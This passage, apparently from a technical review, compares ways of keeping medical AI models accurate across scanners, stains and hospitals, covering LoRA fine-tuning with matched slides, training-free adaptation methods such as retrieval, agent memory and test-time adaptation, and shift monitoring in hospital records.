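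None of the 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested was fully robust. The models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that a simple classifier could identify the hospital from a model's features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training. Correcting the stain colours and adjusting the features for each site reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

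PathoROB does not use matched slides, so its results mix the scanner's effect with differences in surgery, tissue preparation and patients. However, the scanner seems to matter a lot. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plotted the features that one model, Phikon-v2, extracted from lymph-node images from five Dutch centres. Images from the three centres with the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while those from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters.

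### When the ranking holds but the probabilities move

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning each slide from 384 breast cancer patients at one Stockholm hospital on five machines. They used American images to train classifiers on the frozen features of 14 models. The classifiers predicted tumour grade and three markers that guide treatment. They then applied each classifier to all five scans of every Stockholm slide.

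The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, though it was lower for predicting grade on one lower-magnification scanner. But the predicted probabilities for the same slide shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners. Two scanners of the same model gave nearly identical results, so random variation between scans can't explain the shifts.

This can change treatment even though the AUC stays the same. Suppose a clinic offers chemotherapy when the predicted chance of a high-grade tumour is above 50%, and the new scanner adds ten percentage points to every prediction.

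| Patient | High-grade tumour? | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 30% | 40% |
| B | No | 38% | 48% |
| C | Yes | 44% | 54% |
| D | No | 47% | 57% |
| E | Yes | 56% | 66% |
| F | Yes | 70% | 80% |

The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUC is 0.89 on both scanners. With the old scanner, the clinic would treat E and F and miss C. Switching to the new scanner would, by itself, lead the clinic to treat C and D as well, even though D doesn't have a high-grade tumour.

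Thiringer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how often such decisions agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and the task. If a classifier flags 10% of patients on each of two scanners, a kappa of 0.4 means that fewer than half of the patients flagged on one scanner are also flagged on the other.

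CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which had trained on images paired with text, were the most consistent models but weren't among the best at the prediction tasks. Thiringer and colleagues also found that larger or newer models weren't reliably more robust, but Kömen and colleagues found that models with more training data tended to have a higher robustness index, with a correlation of 0.692. The findings may differ because the two studies measured robustness differently. Virchow2, for example, scores well on the robustness index, which measures whether a tile's neighbours show the same class of tissue. It did poorly on Thiringer and colleagues' stricter test of whether each slide kept the same neighbours on every scanner.

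A hospital could try to correct the probabilities with Roschewitz and colleagues' label-free score matching. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested this on small networks that recognise dividing cells. The correction raised one network's F1 score on an unfamiliar scanner from 0.725 to 0.760. But when the researchers reduced the share of dividing cells to 20%, well below that in the training data, the correction lowered the score from 0.609 to 0.566. Another method, which estimates the new prevalence from the model's own outputs, lowered the score from 0.725 to 0.552 even at the natural prevalence, because it treated the scanner's effect as a change in how common dividing cells were.

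Matched slides avoid this problem. If the laboratory scans a few hundred old slides on both machines, any difference in the scores comes from the scanner. The engineers can then work out how to convert one set of scores into the other without knowing any of the diagnoses.

### LoRA without diagnostic labels

Researchers can also use matched scans to train the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) introduced SPECTRA, a method that trains a LoRA adapter on PLISM. It uses a second image of the same tissue instead of a label.

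The researchers freeze the model and add rank-32 adapters, which contain less than 5% as many weights as the model. At each step, they choose two combinations of scanner and stain, such as a Philips scan with one stain and a Leica scan with another, and take tiles from the same 900 locations in each. For every tile in the first image, the model has to pick out the matching tile among the 900 in the second. The matching tile is the positive and the other 899 are the negatives. They then repeat this from the second image to the first.

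All 900 candidates come from the same scanner and stain, so the model has to find the match from the tissue rather than from the scanner's colours or sharpness.

The training goal is a contrastive loss, which rewards similar features for matching tiles and different features for the rest. Leaving out a weighting by tissue type, the loss for one tile is:

loss = −ln [exp(s₊/0.07) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ/0.07)]

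Here s₊ is the similarity between the tile and its match, and the sum covers all the candidates, including the match. If there are three candidates, with a similarity of 0.9 for the match and 0.8 for each of the other two, the fraction in brackets is about 0.68 and the loss is 0.39. If training lowers the other two similarities to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls below 0.01.

The researchers trained the adapter for up to 500 steps, but the best versions came after only 100 to 200. This training requires no diagnoses. Changing the adapter's rank between 8 and 128 made little difference. The researchers then merged the adapter into the model once, so a hospital would use the same adapted model for every scanner.

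### Results on unfamiliar scanners and stains

The researchers applied SPECTRA to seven foundation models. They left two scanners and three stains out of training, then used them to test whether each model could still find the matching tile, this time among 256 candidates. They also trained simple classifiers on each model's features for 38 tasks, such as predicting gene mutations from cancer slides. The table shows the results before and after adaptation.

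| Model | Robustness index | Match found across scanners | Match found across stains | Average AUC, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 86% → 99.5% | 70% → 90% | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 75% → 99.1% | 56% → 88% | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85% → 99.1% | 70% → 90% | 0.679 → 0.688 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 98% → 99.5% | 83% → 92% | 0.673 → 0.690 |
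| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 94% → 99.7% | 76% → 91% | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 76% → 99.7% | 60% → 93% | 0.661 → 0.684 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 87% → 99.5% | 68% → 91% | 0.660 → 0.678 |

The robustness index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the weakest models gained the most. The researchers used PathoROB to decide which version of each adapter to keep, so these gains are somewhat overstated. Choosing among a few versions probably can't account for a gain of 0.366, but it matters more for the smallest gains. The average AUC is better evidence that the models became more useful, because the researchers didn't use it to choose the versions.

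The matching tests are also easier than they sound, because the training data already included the same tissue locations under other conditions. In 30 of the 73 scanner comparisons, both scanners were also in the training data and only the stain was new. Both scanners were new in only 13 comparisons.

Calibration got worse for four of the seven models, and for three of them the change was larger than the variation between training runs. Much of the worsening came from two small sets of breast images. On one, which has only 132 test images, UNI2-h's calibration error rose from 8.4 to 23.4 percentage points even though its classifications improved slightly. With so few images, some of that increase could be due to chance, but a hospital would still have to recheck its thresholds after switching to an adapted model.

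These calibration tests compare a model's confidence with its accuracy on one dataset at a time. They don't measure whether a slide gets the same probability on two scanners, which was the problem Thiringer and colleagues found. More similar features should make the probabilities more similar, but the SPECTRA experiments didn't test this.

Adaptation also made the models worse at telling apart 32 classes in a collection based on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American archive. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. In TCGA, each code for the source of a sample corresponds to one institution and one type of cancer, so a model can use signs of a sample's origin to help predict the cancer type. The researchers couldn't tell whether the adapted models had lost this shortcut, which would be an improvement, or real information about the tissue.

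### Two other ways to use fine-tuning

ScanGen, an earlier method, also learns from matched scans but needs labels for a specific task. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners, kept the foundation model frozen, and trained a small network to transform its features. One part of the loss makes the features more similar for scans of the same specimen from different scanners, and less similar for different specimens from the same scanner. The other part trains the system to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of lung cancer drugs, using labelled slides from public archives.

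Because the two parts train together, the resulting model is useful only for predicting EGFR mutations, and each new task would need its own labels and training. SPECTRA changes the foundation model instead, so developers can use one adapted model for many tasks.

One advantage of ScanGen as evidence is that Carloni and colleagues directly measured whether predictions for the same specimen agreed. Their measure of disagreement fell for all five foundation models, by 8% to 69%, and the AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.034. With only 224 test specimens, the AUC gains may be due to chance.

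The measure of disagreement also has a weakness. It divides the spread of a model's raw outputs by their average size. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 differ by as much as outputs of 2.1 and 2.3, but the first pair scores 11 times higher. A model could therefore appear more consistent just because its outputs became more extreme.

Carloni and colleagues also varied the number of scanners used in training. Training on three scanners reduced disagreement across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. Scanners from different manufacturers worked better than two similar machines, which suggests that PLISM's four Hamamatsu scanners may add less variety than four unrelated ones.

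Filiot and colleagues, like the SPECTRA team, fine-tuned the foundation models themselves without diagnostic labels, and raised the average robustness index across ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. They don't disclose their training method, so nobody outside the team can reproduce it or tell whether it used LoRA. Of the five models that both teams adapted, SPECTRA's final scores are within 0.016 of those from Filiot's team on four and 0.030 higher on Phikon-v2. An adapter with a small share of the model's weights was therefore enough to match the undisclosed method on this index.

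Filiot and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that SPECTRA specifically causes worse calibration. With their method, calibration error rose for five of ten models and fell for the other five, including UNI2-h, whose calibration worsened with SPECTRA.

They argue that correcting a model's final features can't fully remove the scanner's effect and that training has to change the deeper layers. As evidence, they show that fine-tuned H-optimus-0 could match tiles across scanners about eight layers earlier than the original. This shows where the change happened, but they didn't run the same test on a model with corrected final features, so that simpler correction might work nearly as well.

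### What this changes in the case against LoRA

For changes of scanner and stain, SPECTRA is a strong counterexample to the critics' claim that every repair requires new labels and new training. The researchers trained each adapter once, without diagnoses, on tissue from a single Japanese hospital, and the robustness index improved on images from many other centres without a separate adapter for each.

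Developers would still need labelled cases to train a classifier on the adapted model's features. Merging the adapter also changes the features, so developers would have to retrain any classifier built on the old ones. They could reuse the original labels and would have to retrain only once, rather than at every site.

Matched slides also take work to produce, because someone has to choose the tissue, scan it on several machines and check the alignment. Technicians can do this, whereas labeling a rare cancer may require a specialist whom few hospitals employ. PLISM is public, so most hospitals wouldn't have to repeat the work unless their scanner or stain differed greatly from those in the dataset. Matched images are harder to get in radiology, because a second CT scan or mammogram exposes the patient to more radiation.

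For rare diseases, a laboratory can get more training slides from each labelled tumour by staining several slices in different ways, because the original diagnosis normally applies to all of them. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of rare soft-tissue tumours, found that the best foundation models performed well on new stains and scanners, particularly when training included a few slides with varied stains. But extra slices from one tumour don't show how the disease differs between patients, so they can't replace slides from additional cases.

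The same method can't correct for a change in patients or disease. A laboratory can scan one slide on two machines, but it can't produce an image of the same tumour in an older patient or at a hospital where the disease is more common. Training a model to ignore the scanner is also safe because the scanner doesn't affect the diagnosis. A patient's age or the stage of a disease often affects it, so a model trained to ignore them could lose information needed for the diagnosis.

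## Adapting a model without training its weights

Critics of fine-tuning propose keeping the weights fixed and changing other things, such as the examples in the prompt, the documents the model can look up or a record of earlier cases. Test-time adaptation, a related approach, does change some weights, but it learns from the unlabelled images that arrive in daily use. Many of these methods still need a source of correct answers.

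| Approach | What changes | What stays frozen | Labels or feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The model's input | All weights | An answer for each example |
| Comparison with labelled images | The class scores | The image encoder | A few labelled images per class |
| Retrieval | The cases or documents in the prompt | All weights | Answers for past cases, but none for documents |
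| Agent memory | A store of cases, rules or corrected outlines | The underlying model | The correct answer after each case, or a correction when the model is wrong |
| Test-time adaptation | Often the normalisation layers, sometimes the image | Most weights | None for the update itself |
| Transfer from an older clinical model | The choice of each next word | All weights of three models | None beyond the older model's training data |

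### Labelled examples in the prompt

In-context learning means giving a model labelled examples in its prompt, and how much it helps depends heavily on the model. For *SMMILE* (2025), eleven medical experts wrote 111 problems, each with a question about an image and some worked examples. Across 15 models, the examples improved open-ended answers by only 8% on average, and a single irrelevant example could reduce performance by up to 9.5%.

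In *MedGPT-oss* (2026), giving the new model one example raised its score on the Patient-trial benchmark from 48.8% to 55.6%, but giving one to another medical model, Hulu-Med, lowered its score from 51.0% to 47.0%. A hospital would therefore need labelled test cases just to find out whether examples help its own model.

### Comparing new images with labelled ones

Software can also use labelled examples outside the prompt. *PIKACHU* (Kumar, TehraniNasab and colleagues, 2026) passes a handful of labelled images through a frozen encoder and averages the resulting features for each class. A new image gets the label of the class whose average, or prototype, it most resembles. The only trained parameter controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. With the PubMedCLIP encoder, accuracy was 0.69 on skin lesions, 0.72 on retinal scans and 0.79 on diabetic eye disease.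 The reported improvement is over zero-shot use, so it doesn't show whether a linear probe or LoRA would do better with the same labels.

*TCLA* (Jiang and Zhou, 2026) uses the labelled images, known as the support set, to correct the scores a model already produces. Suppose a model gives every chest X-ray a score for "healthy" and a score for "pneumonia", and the hospital has one labelled image of each. Ideally, the correct class for each image would score 1 and the other 0.

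| Labelled image | Healthy score | Pneumonia score | Correction to healthy score | Correction to pneumonia score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Pneumonia | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The model leans towards pneumonia. Now a new X-ray scores 0.4 for healthy and 0.6 for pneumonia. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity is 0.5 to the healthy example and 0.2 to the pneumonia example. The method adds each correction in proportion to the similarity:

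healthy = 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.7) − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.71

pneumonia = 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.29

The answer changes to healthy. If the two similarities were swapped, the scores would be 0.44 and 0.56, and the answer would still be pneumonia. The example assumes that the two labelled images have nothing in common. When they overlap, or there are more of them, TCLA calculates the corrections with ridge regression, a formula that gives the result in one step.

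But similarity doesn't always reflect the disease. If the new X-ray and the healthy example came from the same scanner and the pneumonia example came from a different one, the same arithmetic could turn a correct diagnosis of pneumonia into a wrong one.

Jiang and Zhou tested the method with BioMedCLIP on nine datasets, drawing 50 random support sets for each. They compared it with several trained methods, including a linear probe and LDC, which trains a small module to adjust the scores. These are the balanced accuracies, averaged over the nine datasets:

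| Labelled images per class | TCLA | Linear probe | LDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 67.1% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 75.1% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 78.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% |

Without any labels, the model averaged 58.1%, slightly better than a probe trained on one image per class. TCLA's lead over LDC shrank from 5.5 points with one image per class to 0.3 with sixteen, where LDC was ahead on four of the nine datasets, by as much as 5.0 points on kidney CT scans. The comparison didn't include LoRA or full fine-tuning. Every class had the same number of labelled images, so the results don't show how the methods handle the class imbalance that makes rare diseases difficult.

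### Retrieving cases and documents

A fixed set of examples won't suit every patient. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes Medprompt, which searches a labelled training set for the questions most similar to each new one and puts them in the prompt with their answers. This avoids updating the weights but uses the same labelled data as fine-tuning. If the training set has no case of a rare disease, the closest match may be a case of a more common disease that looks similar, which would point the model towards the wrong diagnosis.

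Retrieving documents doesn't require labelled patient data. Li, Reis and colleagues suggest it as one way to achieve context switching. It works particularly well when guidelines change, because the hospital can replace the document without changing the model. But someone has to remove the old guideline, or the software may retrieve that instead.

Zhao and colleagues found that even the order of the examples in a prompt affects the quality of a model's answers. Their method, Dual-Stream Calibration, freezes the language model. When a question arrives, the method trains two small sets of numbers and adds them to the model's internal representation just before the model chooses a word. It trains one set to make the model less uncertain about its words and the other to fit similar past cases and their answers, presented in different orders. Zhao and colleagues report that the method outperformed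 fine-tuned models and other test-time methods across 13 clinical datasets. However, it still needs past cases with reliable answers, and some of the training now happens when the model is used.

### Memory built from feedback

An agent is a language model that can work through a task in several steps and use other software. *Evo-MedAgent* (Shen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a memory of earlier questions about chest X-rays. After each question, the agent receives the correct answer and stores a description of the case, both answers and advice for similar cases. It also keeps a list of general rules. Before the next question, it retrieves the most relevant entries.

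In one case, a 14-year-old had sudden chest pain, fever and fluid around the left lung. The agent diagnosed pneumonia, but the fluid was blood, and a bony spur on a rib had caused the bleeding. The agent then stored rules to look for signs of bleeding and check the ribs. In a later case, stored rules about fluid around the lung helped it identify a tumour that it had mistaken for a collapsed lung when working without memory.

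Memory raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 0.68 to 0.79 with GPT-5-mini and from 0.76 to 0.87 with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5-mini's accuracy depended on the order of the cases, ranging from 0.76 to 0.82 across three orders. Its accuracy on open-ended questions rose from 0.29 to 0.40, so most of its answers were still wrong. Shen and colleagues did not compare the agent with a fine-tuned model. They also tested only commercial models, and a smaller model that a hospital runs itself might benefit less.

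Stored cases provided most of the gain. On their own, they raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 0.78, while the general rules raised it only to 0.71. Some of the gain from stored cases may come from repetition. The benchmark has 2,500 questions about 675 cases, so a stored answer could reveal part of the answer to a later question about the same case, unless the researchers kept such questions apart.

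The agent also needs the correct answer after every question. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in hospitals is often late, incomplete or wrong. With a rare disease, a wrong diagnosis might stay in the agent's memory for years, and the agent might retrieve it for similar patients.

*From Weight-Space to Memory-Space Adaptation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemSeg-Agent, which instead stores each outline a clinician corrects, along with its image, and retrieves the most similar entries for later images. It uses a frozen version of SAM2, a successor to SAM that can refer back to images it has already processed.

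The system was prepared on one collection of heart ultrasounds and tested on eight patients from another. Its average Dice score was 0.198 without corrected outlines and 0.779 with them. A version of nnU-Net designed for continual learning scored 0.199, but it received no corrected outlines, so the gap shows the value of the new labels, not the advantage of storing them in a memory. A fair comparison would have retrained nnU-Net on the same corrected outlines.

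The system used many labels. Chen and colleagues simulated the clinician by supplying the true outline whenever the model's outline scored below 0.5. The version that stored every correction separately ended with 29 entries for one heart chamber and 114 for another, a total of 143 outlines from eight patients.

Many of those outlines probably helped with the same patient they came from. The published averages imply that the first three patients averaged 0.80 on the left atrium with this version and 0.14 without corrections. If the system had stored nothing until it finished the first patient, that patient could have scored at most 0.43, and the other two would have needed about 0.99 each to reach that average. It is much more likely that corrections to early frames improved later frames of the same heart, so the score of 0.779 probably overstates how well the system would do on a new patient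 before anyone corrects it.

Segmentation accuracy depends heavily on what the memory contains. When Chen and colleagues filled it with images from an unrelated domain or with shuffled labels, the Dice score fell below 0.003.

### Learning from unlabelled images

Test-time adaptation is usually done without correct answers to learn from. Many versions adjust a network's normalisation layers. For each feature, batch normalisation subtracts the average across a group of images, divides by the spread, and applies a scale and a shift learned in training. At a new hospital, software can recalculate the average and spread from local images, which removes a uniform change such as extra brightness.

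This can fail when a batch is unbalanced. Suppose a feature has the value 0 in healthy patients and 10 in sick ones. In a balanced batch the average is 5, so subtracting it gives −5 for healthy patients and +5 for sick ones. If a batch contains only healthy patients, the average is 0, and if it contains only sick patients, the average is 10. Subtracting the average then gives 0 for every patient in either batch, so the network can't use the feature to distinguish the two batches.

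*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) identifies batch normalisation as a major reason why test-time adaptation becomes unstable with small batches, unbalanced classes or a mixture of shifts. Networks that normalise each image separately are more stable but can still collapse and give every image the same label.

Entropy minimisation goes further and trains the scale and shift to make the model's predictions more confident. *UKBOB* (2025) uses it to outline structures in 3D medical scans. Entropy measures uncertainty. For example, a prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Lowering entropy requires no labels but can reinforce a wrong prediction as easily as a correct one.

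Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a model to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital, then adapted it to two others.

| New hospital | Images that are normal | Model's "normal" labels before adaptation | Model's "normal" labels after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
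| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At Hospital 5, the change in the images had moved the features of many tumours into the region that the model labels as normal. Entropy minimisation then pulled all the features in that region closer together, including those of the tumours. Each update shifted the predictions further towards normal, until the model found no tumours. A hospital that monitored only the model's confidence could have mistaken this for an improvement.

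A method called DSBR gives each predicted class the same total weight. If the model labels 85% of images normal and 15% tumour, each predicted tumour counts 5.7 times as much as each predicted normal image. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, balanced accuracy with one type of network was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with ordinary entropy minimisation and 96.5% with DSBR. The benefit was smaller on mammograms, where accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.7%. On brain tumours, accuracy with another type of network fell slightly, from 37.2% to 36.5%.

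The classes in the tissue images were also unusually easy to balance, because half of the images contained tumours. In screening, a model might label 10 of 1,000 images as cancer. DSBR would then give each of those ten 99 times the weight of an image labelled normal, even if most were false alarms. Nielen and colleagues note that the method can perform worse when classes are unbalanced. In a test with photographs that arrived in unbalanced order, one network scored 42.2% with DSBR's default setting and 53.0% with ordinary entropy minimisation. Making DSBR's estimate of the class shares change more slowly raised the network's DSBR score to 56.2%.

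*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods for adapting models that outline structures in seven types of image. Some methods make a new image look more like the training images, while others adjust the model's features or outputs, or use prior knowledge such as the usual shape of an organ. All 20 improved liver outlines on CT, where the best raised the Dice score from 0.660 to 0.850, but only six helped on tissue slides.

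A hospital needs labels to tell which of these results applies to its own images, and it could also use some of those labels for training. In Gu and colleagues' transfers to new sites, five labelled images improved the average Dice score about eleven times as much as adaptation without labels did.

### Carrying clinical knowledge to a newer model

Hospitals may also have to retrain when developers release a better general model, because a LoRA adapter corrects one model's matrices and doesn't carry over to a different model. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reuse the earlier adaptation work.

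Their method, CAPT, runs the new general model alongside an older clinical model and the general model that the clinical one came from. The new model proposes its 20 likeliest next tokens, and CAPT scores each of them:

score = log P(new model) + log P(old clinical model) − log P(old general model)

The last two terms measure how clinical training changed the old model. In a treatment plan for a forearm graft, for example, the new model ranked "cardiac" highest, while CAPT selected the start of "perfusion" (blood flow), which was more relevant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the new model gives "cardiac" a probability of 40% and "perfusion" 20%. If clinical training halved the old model's probability for "cardiac" and quadrupled it for "perfusion", CAPT compares 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and selects "perfusion".

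Ronaghi and colleagues combined a new model, Qwen3-30B, with a clinical model, MeLLaMA-13B. Their method, CAPT, beat Qwen3 alone on eight of twelve measures, though some differences were small. Accuracy on one reasoning task rose from 85.0% to 88.5%, or seven more correct answers out of 200. An automated judge rated 71% of the treatment plans as free of risk, up from 63%, but the share of radiology summaries it rated as free of risk fell from 65% to 57%.

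The comparison didn't include a version of Qwen3 with its own clinical training, so it doesn't show how much a hospital would lose by skipping that step. CAPT also needs enough memory for three models. Because the clinical knowledge comes from the old model, CAPT can't add medical findings made since that model was trained and may carry over outdated advice.

### Where fine-tuning does better

Methods that leave the weights alone are most useful when a hospital has only one or a few labels per class. In Jiang and Zhou's tests, a small trained module performed nearly as well as these methods with sixteen labels per class. With a few hundred labels, fine-tuning can work very well. In *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025), fine-tuning on 512 scans performed about as well as training on a full dataset at least 16 times larger. But half of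 those scans were positive, and few hospitals could find 256 patients with a rare disease.

MemSeg-Agent is an exception to this pattern, because freezing the model was a disadvantage when labels were scarce. Training its second kind of memory adjusts about two million parameters and leaves SAM2 frozen. With all the training labels, this memory averaged 0.896 across ten structures, close to the 0.899 of a fully trained nnU-Net. With a tenth of the labels, nnU-Net led by 0.832 to 0.764 and did better on nine of the ten structures. A fully fine-tuned MedSAM2, a medical version of SAM2, averaged 0.783.

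A frozen model can also lack the features that a task needs. In *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification* (2026), training only the final layer gave the lowest accuracy. Training 7 million of the model's 124 million weights gave about 91% accuracy, and training all of them gave about 96%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, names rare disease detection as a task where good performance often requires fine-tuning part or all of the encoder.

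### Where the labelling work goes

Most of these training-free methods still need someone to choose and label the support set, and that person may have to replace it when a new scanner makes the old images a poor match. *AlpaPICO* (2024), which extracts details from clinical trial reports, found that prompting worked best with a diverse set of annotated examples. A hospital with five cases of a rare disease has few examples to choose from, and they may all show the same stage or form of the disease.

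Replacing a few examples is easier than retraining a model. If a doctor finds a wrong diagnosis in a memory, the hospital can delete that entry, which is much easier than removing the effect of one case from trained weights. MemSeg-Agent loses some of this advantage when it merges similar corrections to save space, because one entry can then contain information from several patients.

Stored cases also create a privacy risk. Evo-MedAgent's memory includes a description of each case and its diagnosis, and a hospital that uses a commercial model would send the retrieved entries to the provider with each new question. Removing names may not be enough to protect a 14-year-old with bleeding caused by a rib spur. The hospital could store fewer details, but the age and unusual cause may make the case useful for diagnosing the next patient.

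## Hospital records and tools in clinical use

Hospital records cover years of ordinary care, so researchers can use them to follow a model's accuracy as patients, tests and staff habits change. They provide weaker evidence about causes than experiments do, because several things often change at once. None of the studies below tests LoRA, and only one uses a foundation model built for records. These studies are still relevant to the critics' claims that a shift makes a model fail and that every repair requires new labels and new training.

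Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. It uses 91 pieces of information, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and where the patient came from. They trained the model, a small network, from scratch on patients from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use on later patients.

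### Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

A hospital that waits for deaths to reveal a problem will find it late. Subasri and colleagues instead compare the model's predictions for two groups of patients, such as those from previous years and those from the last 14 days. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, depends on how similar pairs of predictions are on average:

discrepancy = similarity within the old group + similarity within the new group − 2 × similarity between the groups

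Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and also 0.8 between the two groups. The discrepancy is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0. If the similarity between the groups falls to 0.6, the discrepancy rises to 0.4. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that large. Because the method compares predictions rather than the records, it tends to ignore changes that don't affect the model.

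The method found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, in 2015. It did find shifts at another hospital when doctors there ordered fewer BNP and D-dimer blood tests. The change in test ordering mattered more for this model than the change in how laboratories measured troponin.

The length of the comparison period also affected whether the method detected a shift. It found none over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with the 14-day windows it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, which a hospital comparing whole years could have missed.

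A detected shift in the data may not harm a model's predictions, and checking whether it does requires patient outcomes. Using recorded deaths, Subasri and colleagues found that the AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the changes in blood testing, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP tests.

### Academic and community hospitals

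Five of the Toronto hospitals were academic and two were community hospitals. Models trained at the academic hospitals transferred to the community hospitals, but not the other way round. When a model trained at the community hospitals was used at the academic hospitals, the AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which drops when more of the alarms are false, fell by 0.26.

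Subasri and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because community hospitals admit more people from nursing homes. Another possible explanation is that the academic model had seen more varied patients, since the academic hospitals supplied more than twice as many admissions, from five sites instead of two. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train both models on equal numbers of patients from equal numbers of hospitals.

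Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 at both types of hospital. Training only on community patients raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, the best result there, but the advantage over training on all seven is much smaller than the variation in the results. Fine-tuning a model for each hospital type by training only its final layer, which is close to a linear probe, helped at every hospital except one.

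More data sometimes made the model worse. As the researchers fine-tuned on more community patients, performance at the academic hospitals fell steadily. At the hospital that didn't benefit from fine-tuning, the model did best when they removed one other hospital from the training data. Those two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in a category made up mainly of palliative care, for which the model was also least accurate. Patients with similar blood results may die in hospital more often where more of them have come for palliative care. The same results would then indicate different risks at the two hospitals, which is a concept shift, and pooling their patients would obscure that difference.

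### Updating a model during the pandemic

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) note in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that researchers have established good practice for building clinical models but have done much less work on maintaining them. Subasri and colleagues compared several ways of maintaining a model in a simulation that ran from March 2019 to August 2020. Training the network further on recent patients when their method detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged.

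The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports that updating the model raised its AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is almost certainly a mistake. AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, but it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five disease groups with reported figures. The difference was statistically significant, so updating probably did help, but by much less than 0.44. The researchers also appear to have chosen the update settings on the same 18 months they used to measure the gain, which would overstate the benefit a hospital should expect.

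Recalibration can't raise the AUC, so any real gain in AUC came from the further training. But the comparison didn't include recalibration, so it doesn't show whether a new threshold would have been enough for decisions on the ward.

The best version trained on patients from the previous 60 days. The paper doesn't give the number of labelled patients, but the study averaged about 37 patients a day across the seven hospitals, so 60 days would supply roughly 2,200. Nobody had to label them because hospital records show who died. Rare diagnoses don't come with labels in this way, and 2,200 patients would include only about one with a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000, if the disease is no more common among inpatients than in the general population.

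Training for longer at each update made the network overfit to recent patients and lose what it had learned from earlier ones. Training on all patients worked better than training only on those whose outcome the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had flagged.

### Moving a records model to another hospital

A foundation model can reduce the number of local outcomes a hospital needs. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, tested this with a model trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next event in each record, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a blood test. They applied it to records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to MIMIC-IV, a collection of emergency and intensive-care records from Boston.

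At each site, researchers froze the model and trained linear probes for eight tasks: predicting death, a long stay, readmission and five abnormal blood results. For comparison, they trained gradient-boosted trees on local data. In this method, each small decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The unchanged Stanford model matched trees trained on all the local labels and did 13% better when few labels were available.

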